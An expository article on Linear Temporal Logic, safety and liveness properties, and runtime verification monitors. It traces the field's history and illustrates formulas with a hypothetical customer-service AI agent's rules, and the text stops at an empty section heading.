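# Linear Temporal Logic for AI safety: safety properties, liveness properties and runtime verification

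## Traces and the operators of Linear Temporal Logic

Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time. It extends propositional logic with operators that have meanings such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A requirement like "the agent never reads an account before it has verified the customer" can then be written as a formula that a computer can check. Amir Pnueli brought logic of this kind into program verification in 1977, and engineers have since used it mostly on hardware designs, protocols and concurrent software. AI safety researchers have applied it to reinforcement learners and to agents built on language models, which also act over many steps.

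A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Both terms go back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks the record of a run against a formula as the record grows. Whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property largely determines what the monitor can establish while the system is still running.

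### Programs that are not meant to stop

*Tense & temporality* (Astarte, 2025), a history of the logic of time in computing, describes how, in the 1960s, Robert Floyd attached logical assertions to points in a program's flowchart and traced the intended execution through them to show that the output would meet certain conditions. Tony Hoare worked in the same style. The resulting statements concern only two moments, the start and the end of a run. A program is partially correct if, whenever it starts on a permitted input and stops, its output is right. It is totally correct if it also stops on every permitted input.

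Partial and total correctness are of no use to someone who relies on an operating system, which should run until the machine is switched off. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli calls halting "rather an abnormal situation" for such a system. A program that never halts is partially correct with respect to any specification, even if it erases the disk, because it never produces a final output that could be wrong. It also fails every specification of total correctness, however well it works, because total correctness requires it to halt.

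Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, pointed out that one cannot infer what two programs compute when run concurrently from what each computes alone, since they may interfere with each other. Suppose one program adds 1 to a shared number y in a single step, while another first copies y into a private variable t and then sets y to t + 1. Run alone, the two programs produce the same output for every input. Two copies of the first, started together at y = 0, always leave y at 2, but two copies of the second may leave it at 1, because both can copy the 0 before either writes back. A specification of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two programs, because they differ only in their intermediate steps.

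### What Pnueli proposed

Pnueli's specifications describe a system's whole execution. A system consists of a set of states S (possibly infinite), a transition relation R that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state s₀. An execution is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which R links each state to the next. Since a state may have several successors, one system usually has many executions. In a concurrent program, the state records each processor's position in its own code and the values of the shared data, and at each step a scheduler lets one processor move. Pnueli required the scheduling to be fair, meaning that no processor waits forever while it is able to move. He suggested that the model could also describe robots and even biological systems, provided that they change in discrete steps.

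Pnueli then reduced the usual notions of correctness to two. *Invariance* means that a condition holds in every state of every execution. Examples are freedom from division by zero and mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes are never both inside a stretch of code that only one may occupy. *Eventuality* means that whenever one condition arises, another holds then or later. The specification of the operating system is an eventuality, because it requires that whenever a program requests a resource, the system eventually grants it. The older notions are special cases of these two. Partial correctness is the invariance "if the program is at its exit, the output is right", and total correctness is the eventuality that a program started on a permitted input reaches its exit with a right output.

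Invariances and eventualities require different proofs. To prove an invariance, it is enough to show that the condition holds at s₀ and that every transition preserves it, though the condition often has to be strengthened first for the induction to work. Proving an eventuality requires a chain of steps, each guaranteed to follow the one before. In a concurrent program, that guarantee usually depends on fair scheduling, since an unfair scheduler might never give the relevant processor a turn.

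One could write all this in ordinary logic with explicit time variables. An invariance needs one variable ("at every time t") and an eventuality needs two ("for every t₁ there is a t₂, no earlier than t₁"). Pnueli found this approach too powerful for the purpose and turned to tense logic, which the philosopher Arthur Prior had developed in the 1950s. Tense logic replaces dates with operators such as "it will be the case that". Pnueli knew it from a 1971 textbook by Nicholas Rescher and Alasdair Urquhart. According to Astarte, a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania had shown him a work by Rescher on the logic of commands, which did not help directly but cited the textbook.

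Pnueli kept only two operators from the textbook's system, F for "eventually" and G for "always", counted the present as part of the future, and left out the operators for the past. Pnueli also showed that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula of this language holds in all executions of a system with finitely many states. Lamport (2010) recalled in *Temporal Logic* that he expected "yet another of the useless formalisms" from a Stanford seminar on the subject in 1977–78, but considered attending it one of the best decisions of his life.

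### Traces, prefixes and properties

Modern LTL leaves the inner states of the system aside and keeps only a few statements about them. An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false at each step of a run. Consider a customer-service agent, a language model that chats with customers, can look up their accounts and can settle refunds. Four propositions are enough to state two rules for it:

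- v: the agent verifies the customer's identity at this step
- a: the agent reads the customer's account data at this step
- r: the customer requests a refund at this step
- p: the agent pays or refuses the refund at this step

Before the logic can be applied, something has to determine from chat messages and database calls when each of these is true, which is itself a hard problem.

A *trace* is an infinite sequence σ = σ₀ σ₁ σ₂ …, where σᵢ is the set of atomic propositions true at step i. Four propositions give sixteen possible sets, and an orderly conversation starts with {r}, {v}, {a}, {p}. A *prefix* is a finite initial part σ₀ … σₙ of a trace, which is all an observer has seen at any moment. A *property* is the set of traces that meet some requirement. Every LTL formula determines a property, the set of traces that satisfy it.

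Real conversations end, so they must be extended to fit an infinite trace. *Proving Precedence Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1983) extends the trace of a program that stops by repeating its last state forever. This works for propositions that describe a lasting condition, but the four above mark events. If the last state records the agent settling a refund, repeating it would mean that the agent settles the same refund again and again. A finished conversation should therefore continue with empty steps.

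### The operators

The grammar of LTL is short. If q stands for any atomic proposition, the formulas are

φ ::= true | q | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

and adding O φ to the list gives LTL with a past operator. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are the usual abbreviations. F φ abbreviates true U φ, G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

Truth is always relative to a step. The table gives the conditions for a trace σ and a step i.

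| Formula | Read as | True at step i exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| q | "q" | q belongs to σᵢ |
| X φ | "next φ" | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| F φ | "eventually φ" | φ is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ | "always φ" | φ is true at every step j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | "φ until ψ" | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j |
| φ W ψ | "φ until ψ, or for ever" | φ U ψ is true at step i, or G φ is |
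| O φ | "once φ" | φ is true at some step j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i |

A trace *satisfies* a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Every operator except X includes the present step, so F p is true at the step where the agent pays. φ U ψ requires ψ to hold eventually, whereas φ W ψ is also true if φ holds forever and ψ never does.

The order of nested operators matters. G F q means that at every step, q is true then or at some later step, so q is true infinitely often. F G q means that from some step on, q is always true. A trace on which q alternates between true and false satisfies G F q but not F G q. G, F and U can also be expanded one step at a time. G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ X G φ, F φ to φ ∨ X F φ, and φ U ψ to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)), so each formula splits into a condition on the current step and a condition on the rest of the trace.

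LTL is "linear" because every step has exactly one successor; branching-time logics describe a tree of possible futures instead.

### Two rules for the customer-service agent

The first rule is that the agent reads account data only after it has verified the customer:

G(a → O v)

Aloud: "always, if the agent reads account data, then it has at some point verified the customer's identity, now or earlier." The second rule is that refund requests get an answer:

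G(r → F p)

Aloud: "always, if the customer requests a refund, then now or later the agent pays or refuses it."

An example trace is {r}, {v}, {a}, {p}, followed by empty steps forever. To evaluate the two formulas by hand, one works out the truth value of each subformula at each step, then reads down the column under G to check whether the formula inside it holds at every step.

| Step | True propositions | O v | a → O v | F p | r → F p |
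|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | v | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | a | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | p | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4, 5, 6, … | none | yes | yes | no | yes |

At step 0, a → O v is true even though O v is false, because the agent reads nothing at that step. Similarly, r → F p is true from step 4 on because no request is made. Both columns contain only "yes", so the trace satisfies both rules.

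If we swap steps 1 and 2, the agent reads the account before verifying the customer. At step 1, a is true and O v is false, so the first rule fails, and the verification at step 2 does not change that. The second rule still holds. If instead the original conversation continues with another request at step 4 and no reply ever follows, the second rule fails and the first holds. This failure depends on the entire infinite remainder of the trace, so someone watching at step 4, or even step 4,000, could not rule out a later reply.

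Both formulas require less than their English versions may suggest. A single p is enough for every request before it, so an agent that receives three requests and then settles only one satisfies G(r → F p). Because of how p was chosen, an agent that refuses everyone also satisfies it. In the other formula, a single v permits all later reading, even for a second person who takes over the keyboard. If a log mixed several customers, one customer's verification would permit access to another's account. The simplest fix is to use a separate trace for each customer.

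F p also sets no deadline. Pnueli deliberately set aside the question of whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. The formula G(r → (p ∨ X p ∨ X X p)) uses X to require an answer within two steps of each request, but it measures the delay in steps rather than seconds.

### Which operators came later

Only F and G date from the 1977 paper. X followed in 1979, when, as Astarte reports, Pnueli adopted a "next" operator like one Fred Kröger had already used in a logic for programs. Prior had discussed such an operator in the 1960s under the letter T, for "tomorrow", and credited it to the logician Dana Scott. Lamport disliked the operator and thought that logics containing it could express too much. This matters in practice because the truth of a formula with X depends on how finely the record divides the run, and an agent's log may count a database call as one step or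 as two.

U has a longer story. Hans Kamp studied it as a logician in 1968, and Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues (1980), in *On the temporal analysis of fairness*, brought it into the logic of programs because certain requirements of responsiveness and fairness needed it. First come, first served is one of these. Let r₁ and r₂ mean that two users have a request outstanding, and g₁ and g₂ that they hold the resource. Manna and Pnueli wrote the rule in 1983 in the form

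(r₁ ∧ ¬r₂ ∧ ¬g₂) → (¬g₂ U g₁)

which means that if the first user is waiting and the second has neither asked nor been served, the second gets nothing until the first is served. With a G in front it applies at every step.

Gabbay and colleagues also showed that adding U makes the language expressively complete, meaning that it can define exactly the properties that first-order logic can define using the atomic propositions, the order of the steps, and the phrases "for every step" and "for some step". LTL still cannot express some simple patterns. For example, no LTL formula over q alone expresses that q is true at every even-numbered step and may be true or false at the others.

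Manna and Pnueli introduced W in 1981 as a weak form of "until". In their 1983 paper, they named it "unless" and based their proof method for precedence on it.

*The glory of the past* (Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck, 1985) reintroduced past operators such as O. *Once and for all*, by Kupferman, Pnueli and Vardi, describes it as long known that these operators add no expressive power to linear temporal logics. The agent's first rule illustrates this. G(a → O v) is equivalent to (¬a) W v, "no reading of account data until the customer is verified, or no reading ever", which uses only a future operator. If the agent never verifies the customer, both formulas forbid all reading. If it does, both forbid reading before the first verification and allow it from that step on.

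In other cases, the translation can make a formula much longer. In his 2025 lecture *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Moshe Vardi cites a proof that formulas with past operators can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent without them. He adds that the designers of industrial specification languages avoided these operators because they are awkward to implement, but that the operators matter for writing requirements. Rules for agents are an example, since many of them have the form "only if such-and-such has happened first".

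Older ways of writing precedence can differ from O in how they treat events in the same step. In 1983 Manna and Pnueli used an operator "precede" for what they called the absence of unsolicited response, the requirement that nobody receives a resource without having asked for it. Their operator requires the earlier event to come strictly first, while O also accepts both events in the same step. If a log records an identity check (v) and a database read (a) in one step, G(a → O v) accepts it and the strict version does not, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which the company meant.

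### Three uses of one formula

People use a formula such as G(a → O v) in three ways. In *model checking*, an algorithm takes a model of the system, its states and transitions, and determines whether every trace of the model satisfies the formula. Pnueli's decision procedure of 1977 already did this in principle, and Vardi gives a running time for LTL that is linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. *Runtime verification* checks the run that is taking place. A monitor needs no model and can start from a log, but its verdict covers only that run. *Synthesis* starts from the formula and constructs a system that satisfies it whatever the users do, with a worst-case complexity that is doubly exponential in the formula's length. For the customer-service agent, model checking would require a usable model of everything the language model might do in any conversation,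 which nobody has. It is more realistic to check or synthesise the small program between the agent and the database, and to use a monitor for the rest.

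## Safety properties and liveness properties

A run breaks a safety property, such as the verification rule G(a → O v), at a particular step, but it breaks a liveness property, such as the refund rule G(r → F p), only over the whole infinite trace. Lamport (1977) named these two kinds of requirement in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

Lamport's opening example was a producer that puts messages into a shared buffer with room for b messages and a consumer that takes them out. One safety property is that the producer never writes to a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. One liveness property is that the two never stop sending and receiving. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024), he recalled that he was generalising Floyd's partial correctness and termination. He took both names from Petri nets, a graphical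 model of concurrent systems in which they have different meanings. His 1977 paper left the distinction informal. Lamport defined safety exactly in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later.

### Exact definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety and liveness for infinite sequences of program states, and the definitions apply unchanged to traces. Let P be a property, let σ and β be traces, and let α be a finite sequence of steps. Let αβ be the trace that starts with α and continues with β.

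P is a safety property if and only if ∀σ [σ ∉ P → ∃α (α is a prefix of σ ∧ ∀β αβ ∉ P)]

P is a liveness property if and only if ∀α ∃β αβ ∈ P

P is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite prefix with no continuation that satisfies P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

Under the definition of safety, anything may count as the "bad thing" if it meets two conditions. It must be irremediable, because a property that allowed later steps to make up for it would not forbid it outright. It must also happen at an identifiable point, by the end of some particular prefix.

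Alpern and Schneider reasoned that the "good thing" in a liveness property must always remain possible. If some partial execution had no continuation that satisfied the property, that partial execution would itself be a bad thing, and the property would be at least partly a safety property. Unlike a bad thing, a good thing need not happen at any one point. Starvation freedom, for example, requires that a process make progress infinitely often, so its good thing is an infinite collection of events.

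This argument rules out any wider definition of liveness, but not a narrower one. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, had described a liveness property as one on which execution eventually reaches some desirable state. Alpern and Schneider considered two stricter candidates and rejected both:

- *Absolute liveness* requires that P contain at least one trace, and that putting any finite sequence in front of a trace in P give another trace in P. The refund rule fails this test. A trace on which nothing ever happens satisfies G(r → F p), but with {r} in front of it, it does not.
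- *Uniform liveness* requires a single continuation β that works after every α. It excludes the requirement "if A holds at the start, then from some point on B always holds; otherwise, from some point on B never holds". No single β suits both cases, although in both of them something has to happen eventually.

They did not think anyone could prove a definition of liveness correct, because "good thing" is not a well-defined concept. Instead, they asked anyone who preferred a narrower definition to produce a property that meets their broader one but does not seem to be a liveness property.

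### Five requirements and the effect of a deadline

The table applies the definitions to five requirements on the agent.

| Requirement | Formula | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading before verification | G(a → O v) | Safety | Once the agent reads without having verified, no continuation helps |
| An answer to every request | G(r → F p) | Liveness | After any prefix, the agent can still answer |
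| An answer within 3 steps | G(r → (p ∨ X p ∨ X X p ∨ X X X p)) | Safety | A request with no answer at that step or the next three is a bad prefix |
| At least one answer | F p | Liveness | Any prefix can continue with p |
| Answers infinitely often | G F p | Liveness | Any prefix can continue with p at every step |

Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Manolios and Trefler (2003) discuss one of Martin Rem's examples. In the agent's letters it is r ∧ F ¬r, which means that the customer requests a refund at step 0 and at some later step does not. A trace without a request at step 0 violates the formula immediately, so it is not a liveness property. A trace with a request at every step also violates the formula but has no bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. Only the property that contains every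 trace is both. The empty property, which no trace satisfies, is a safety property because every prefix is bad.

The second and third rows differ only because of the deadline. After {r}, ∅, ∅, ∅ the agent has permanently broken the three-step rule, but it can still satisfy the refund rule. A rule with a limit of three million steps could also be permanently broken in this way. No fixed deadline, however long, is equivalent to the refund rule. If the first request waits one step for its answer, the second waits two, the third three, and so on, the agent answers every request but eventually misses any fixed deadline.

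A customer who asks for a refund wants an answer within a reasonable time, but a liveness property only guarantees an answer eventually. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) quotes a later remark by Lamport that liveness is "always an approximation to the property we really care about". Lamport wrote that we want a program to finish within a hundred years, but proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing. A proof that the program eventually finishes still shows that it contains no infinite loop.

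A deadline in seconds is a safety property only if time is assumed to keep advancing. Suppose that each step carries a clock reading and that the agent must answer within ten seconds. If the readings approached ten seconds without ever reaching it, the agent could fail to answer and no prefix would show that the deadline had passed. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. In practice, an agent that hangs may write nothing to its log, so a missed deadline appears there only if something else, such as a regular clock tick, keeps adding steps. Legal duties to report an incident within a set number of hours are deadlines of this kind too.

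### Safety properties and invariants

Pnueli's invariances, conditions that hold in every state, are all safety properties, but many safety properties are not invariances. Katoen's example is a cash machine that may pay out money only after the customer has entered the correct PIN. Whether a withdrawal is allowed depends on what happened earlier, so no condition on the withdrawal step alone can express the rule. G(a → O v) is also a safety property but not an invariance, because the atomic propositions true when the agent reads the account are not enough to determine whether it verified the customer ten steps earlier.

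Lamport ran into this difficulty in 1977 with his bakery algorithm, in which processes take numbers, like customers in a shop, to decide which enters a critical section next. He wanted to prove that they enter in the order they arrive, but he could not state this directly as an invariant because it concerns a sequence of events. One solution was to add a fictitious clock and have the processes record their arrival times, but he preferred to imagine a version of the program in which the earlier process, once inside the critical section, never leaves it. He then proved as an invariant that, in this version, the later process never enters.

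Any safety property can be turned into an invariant by adding variables to the program. Lamport asserted this in 1977 and says that it became obvious once safety had a rigorous definition. In the extreme case, a variable stores the whole prefix so far, and the invariant is that this prefix is not bad. The verification rule needs only one bit, which starts as "no", changes to "yes" when the agent verifies the customer, and has to be "yes" whenever the agent reads account data. A small program between the agent and the database can store such a bit, so rules of this form are comparatively easy to implement.

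### Every property combines the two kinds

The verification rule (¬a) W v allows the agent never to verify anyone. Replacing W with U makes verification compulsory, and the resulting requirement, (¬a) U v, combines safety and liveness. If the agent reads too early, the violation occurs at an identifiable step, but if it waits forever, no single step is the violation. Alpern and Schneider split "E₁ until E₂" into a safety property, that nothing other than E₁ happens before E₂, and a liveness property, that E₂ eventually happens. Here those properties are (¬a) W v and F v. Total correctness splits in the same way into partial correctness and termination.

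They proved that every property can be split this way. The proof is shortest with closures, which Manolios and Trefler use. Let T be the set of all traces. The closure of P, written cl(P), is the set of traces whose every prefix can be extended to a trace in P.

1. *cl(P) contains P.* Any prefix of a trace in P has the rest of that trace as its continuation.
2. *cl(P) is a safety property.* If σ lies outside cl(P), some prefix α of σ has no continuation in P. Every other trace that begins with α also has this prefix, so it lies outside cl(P) as well.
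3. *L = P ∪ (T \ cl(P)) is a liveness property.* Take any finite sequence α. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting trace belongs to L. If it has none, every trace that begins with α lies outside cl(P) and therefore belongs to L.
4. *cl(P) ∩ L = P.* The only traces of L that lie in cl(P) are those of P, and by step 1 all of P lies in cl(P).

L holds when a run either satisfies P or has already broken it beyond repair. Including the runs beyond repair does no harm because cl(P) excludes them. Katoen adds that this split is the sharpest possible, in the sense that in any other split of P, the safety part contains cl(P) and L contains the liveness part. For (¬a) U v, the closure is (¬a) W v, and L is F(a ∨ v), "the agent eventually reads or verifies". This is weaker than F v, but combining either one with the safety part gives the same property, because the safety part forbids a read before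 the first verification.

In *Recognizing safety and liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1987) turned the proof into a mechanical procedure on Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often, and rejects the trace if it reaches a step for which it has no transition. An automaton for (¬a) U v needs two states. It starts in a waiting state and stays there while both a and v are false. When v is true, it moves to an accepting state and remains there whatever follows. If a is true and v is false while it is in the waiting state, it has no transition and rejects the trace.

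Removing any states that cannot reach an accepting state (this automaton has none) and making all the others accepting gives the safety part. The automaton then also accepts traces in which neither a nor v ever occurs, so it recognises (¬a) W v. For a deterministic automaton such as this one, directing every missing transition to a new accepting state that the automaton never leaves gives the liveness part, here F(a ∨ v). If the first construction leaves the set of accepted traces unchanged, the property is a safety property. If the resulting automaton accepts every trace, the property is a liveness property.

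### How natural the division is

The original proof used topology, following a suggestion by the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines the distance between two different traces as 2⁻ʲ, where j is the first step at which they differ, so traces that agree for longer are closer together. A set of traces is closed if it contains every trace that its members approach arbitrarily closely, and dense if its members come arbitrarily close to every possible trace. Safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

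The refund rule, for example, is not closed. Suppose the customer asks at step 0 and the agent answers at step n. The traces for n = 1, 2, 3, … all satisfy the rule, but they converge to the trace in which the agent never answers, and that trace violates the rule.

Alpern and Schneider took the simplicity of this picture as a sign that their definitions capture something fundamental. Their other theorem in the same paper makes the decomposition look less impressive. As long as there are at least two possible steps, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. To see how, take F G r, "from some step on, the customer requests a refund at every step", and F G ¬r, "from some step on, the customer never requests one". Both are liveness properties, and no trace satisfies both. The verification rule is therefore equivalent to

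(G(a → O v) ∨ F G r) ∧ (G(a → O v) ∨ F G ¬r)

Each bracket is a liveness property, since any prefix can continue in a way that makes its right-hand side true, but together they express a pure safety property. Any property can be expressed by combining liveness properties in this way, so the fact that every requirement splits into a safety part and a liveness part is poor evidence that the division is natural. Safety properties cannot be combined in this way to express the refund rule, because any intersection of safety properties is again a safety property.

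Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness because the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. F G r and F G ¬r are an extreme case, since no execution satisfies both. A company can therefore write two rules that are impossible to satisfy together, even though the agent could always still satisfy either one alone.

Better support for the division comes from proof methods. In 1987, Alpern and Schneider showed, for a large class of properties that Büchi automata can specify, that safety properties correspond to proofs by invariance and liveness properties to well-foundedness arguments, which measure the distance to the good thing and show that this distance cannot keep shrinking for ever. Manna and Pnueli observed in 1990 that one could attribute most of the division's advantages to separating safety properties from all others. On that view, liveness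 is one way to describe the properties that are not safety properties, and not necessarily the best.

*Classifying Properties* (Naumovich and Clarke, 2000) argues that deciding whether a property is safety, liveness or neither can take considerable mathematical insight, and proposes a different taxonomy. A formula's appearance can mislead. The formula q W F(q → s) contains an "eventually", but every trace satisfies it: if q is ever false, then q → s is true at that step, and if q is never false, G q holds. Software such as Spot can now classify LTL formulas. Its documentation page *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* lists a formula of this shape among safety properties that do not look like safety properties.

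### Conflicting rules and fairness

Whether a property is a liveness property depends on all conceivable continuations, including those that other rules exclude. Let c mean that the conversation closes, and suppose the company adds the rule G(c → G ¬p), which forbids the agent to settle anything from then on. The prefix {r}, {c} violates neither this rule nor the refund rule. But no continuation satisfies both, because the agent must still settle the request and is no longer allowed to. Together, the two rules forbid closing a conversation while a request is open, although neither does so alone.

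A safety property S and a liveness property L are *machine closed* if every prefix that S permits has a continuation that satisfies both. An online discussion, *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, gives a counterexample in which a number x starts at 1 or 2, can change only by doubling, and must eventually equal 17. The requirement to reach 17 is a liveness property, but the safety requirements on the starting value and doubling make it impossible from the start.

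Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber argued in 1990 that such cases expose a flaw in Alpern and Schneider's definition, since a liveness property should constrain only infinite behaviour. They recommended that every specification be machine closed. In *Preserving Liveness* (1991), Abadi, Alpern and colleagues agreed that most reasonable specifications are machine closed, but thought that avoiding the others was neither desirable nor possible. Some abstract specifications are simpler without machine closure, and the standard steps for proving that a detailed specification implements an abstract one can destroy machine closure. They attributed the problem to the nature of liveness, not to the definition. Checking each of an agent's rules separately is therefore not enough.

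Fairness assumptions are the most common liveness properties that avoid such conflicts. Lamport needed one in 1977, because a process that freezes inside its critical section keeps all the others out for ever. To prove liveness properties he considered only "legitimate" executions, in which every process that has not halted moves infinitely often. His safety proofs needed no such restriction, since an execution that stalls does nothing forbidden. Later work distinguishes two strengths:

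- *Weak fairness*: if an action is possible at every step from some point on, it happens infinitely often.
- *Strong fairness*: if an action is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often.

Katoen's lecture gives an example where the difference matters. Two threads share a semaphore, a variable that a thread must take before it enters the critical section and give back when it leaves. The program guarantees that the threads are never in the critical section together, but not that each gets a turn, because on one trace the first thread enters repeatedly while the second waits forever. The second thread could enter whenever the semaphore is free, which happens infinitely often but never continuously, so weak fairness permits this trace and strong fairness excludes it. According to the online discussion, one can add such conditions freely without losing machine closure, as long as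 they concern actions that the safety part allows.

The customer-service agent can follow the refund rule only if the payment service works often enough. If s means that the service is available, a more realistic rule is G F s → G(r → F p), which the agent cannot violate if the service goes down permanently. But no finite log can disprove the assumption G F s, so the agent's operator could blame any delay on a service that has not come back yet.

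### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

Manna and Pnueli's 1990 classification replaces the division into safety and liveness with a hierarchy. Each property is defined by which prefixes are acceptable and how many prefixes of a trace must be acceptable. In the table, φ is a condition on only the present and the past, so a prefix is enough to evaluate φ at the prefix's last step.

| Class | Acceptable prefixes | Form | Example |
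|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | G φ | G(a → O v) |
| Guarantee | At least one | F φ | F p |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | G F φ | G(r → F p) |
| Persistence | All from some point on | F G φ | F G ¬r |

The refund rule belongs to the recurrence class because it is equivalent to "infinitely often, no request is open". Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation class, which contains F r → F p, "if the customer ever requests a refund, the agent settles one at some point". Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity class, which contains strong fairness. Every obligation property is also a recurrence property and a persistence property, and the reactivity class contains all the other classes in the hierarchy.

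The negation of a safety property is always a guarantee property, and vice versa. Liveness has no such symmetry. The hierarchy also differs from the older division into safety and liveness. For example, F p and (¬a) U v are both guarantee properties, but only F p is a liveness property. A monitor can confirm from a finite prefix that the agent has satisfied either one.

Spot's documentation classifies 55 LTL patterns that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties, and 6 belong to other classes. These figures suggest that safety properties make up much of what people want to specify, although they don't measure how often engineers use each pattern.

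### Safety properties and AI safety

A requirement is a safety property because of its logical form, not because violating it causes harm. For example, "the agent never greets the same customer twice" is a safety property, even though a second greeting would harm nobody. AI safety is about preventing harm, whatever the logical form of the requirement.

As Katoen points out, a system that does nothing easily satisfies a safety property. An agent that never opens the database satisfies G(a → O v), along with any other rule of the form "never do this" or "do this only after that". Manna and Pnueli describe a specification of mutual exclusion whose writer forgot to require that processes ever enter their critical sections, so a system in which no process ever does so satisfies the specification. They recommend using the classes of properties as a checklist so that the writer notices the missing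 liveness property.

Adding a liveness property helps only if it requires the right event. The refund rule doesn't, because a refusal counts as an answer. To require payments, the company would need separate propositions for an eligible request (e) and an actual payment (m), and a rule such as G(e → F m). Someone would then have to decide which requests are eligible.

Failing to act can also cause harm. Suppose a customer reports a stolen bank card (k) and the agent should block it (b). The rule G(k → F b) is meant only to protect the customer, but it is a liveness property, so an agent that keeps postponing the block never produces a bad prefix. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, which the agent violates if it does not block the card in time. The protection then depends on the length of the deadline, because a thief can empty the account within minutes.

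## What a monitor can conclude from a finite trace

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but a monitor only has a finite prefix. If a customer has reported a stolen card and the agent has not blocked it yet, the rest of the trace could still satisfy or violate the rule G(k → F b).

A monitor can run online, next to the system, or offline, on a recorded log. Checking a single run takes far less computation than model checking, but it provides less information. A model checker that finds a system in the same state twice can conclude that the system could repeat the loop forever. A monitor's trace records only a few propositions, so two identical steps may come from different internal states, and the monitor cannot draw the same conclusion.

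### Three verdicts

The counterpart of a bad prefix is a good prefix, one whose every continuation satisfies the formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, base a monitor's verdict on these two notions, which they took from Kupferman and Vardi:

- *violated*, if the prefix is bad
- *satisfied*, if the prefix is good
- *inconclusive*, if some continuations satisfy the formula and others violate it

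The formula (¬a) U v requires the agent to verify the customer and to read nothing before that. The prefix {r} is inconclusive, {r}, {v} is good, and {r}, {a} is bad. Bauer and colleagues considered two truth values misleading in such cases. A monitor limited to "true" and "false" would have to give {r} the same verdict as one of the other two prefixes. If it answered "true", its operator could not distinguish an agent that can no longer break the rule from one that has not read anything yet.

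Definite verdicts are final, since every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and the same holds for good prefixes. Leucker's *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* names two maxims that this semantics meets. Impartiality forbids a definite verdict while some continuation would still lead to a different one. Anticipation requires the definite verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one.

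### Building the monitor

The definition refers to infinitely many continuations, which no program can try out one by one. Bauer and colleagues replace them with a finite-state machine, which they compute from the formula φ before monitoring begins:

1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. These automata may be nondeterministic, so the same step can lead from one state to several.
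3. For each state, check whether the automaton could accept any trace at all if it started there. It can if the state leads to a loop that contains an accepting state, and an algorithm finds all such states in linear time.
4. Reinterpret both machines as automata on finite sequences, and make exactly the states that passed the check accepting. The first machine now accepts a prefix if some continuation satisfies φ, and the second accepts it if some continuation violates φ.
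5. Make both machines deterministic. Each state of the new machine stands for the set of states in which the old one could be.
6. Run the two side by side as a single machine (their product) and merge states that behave identically. The output is "violated" if the first machine rejects the prefix, "satisfied" if the second rejects it, and "inconclusive" if both accept.

For (¬a) U v, both automata stay in their initial states as long as the agent neither reads nor verifies. If the agent verifies, the automaton for the negation has no transition left, so the verdict is "satisfied". If the agent reads without having verified, the automaton for the formula has no transition left, so the verdict is "violated". The monitor has three states, one per verdict. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same form, (¬spawn) U init, for C++ programs, where the initialisation order of global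 objects is undefined. The formula forbids a program from starting a thread before initialisation is complete.

The monitor for a formula of length n can have up to 2^(2^O(n)) states, because step 2 can make the automata exponentially larger than the formula and step 5 can add a second exponential. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas require a doubly exponential number of states. A program can avoid the second exponential by skipping step 5 and storing, during the run, the set of states the nondeterministic automata could be in. This saves memory but takes some extra computation at every step.

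Bauer and colleagues tested how often monitor size is a problem in practice, using the 97 usable LTL formulas from the survey of specifications behind Dwyer's patterns. For 43 of them, the construction produced a one-state monitor that always outputs "inconclusive". For the other 54, the number of states was comparable to the length of the formula, and nearly all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. The worst-case size therefore matters little for formulas like these. The 43 useless monitors are a greater concern, because people had written those formulas as requirements for systems. Spot's classification, in which safety properties dominate, counts each pattern only once.

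The refund rule G(r → F p) also produces a one-state monitor. The automaton for the rule never rejects, because the agent can still answer any pending request later. The automaton for its negation never rejects either, because after any prefix the agent could receive another request and ignore it forever.

### Rewriting the formula at each step

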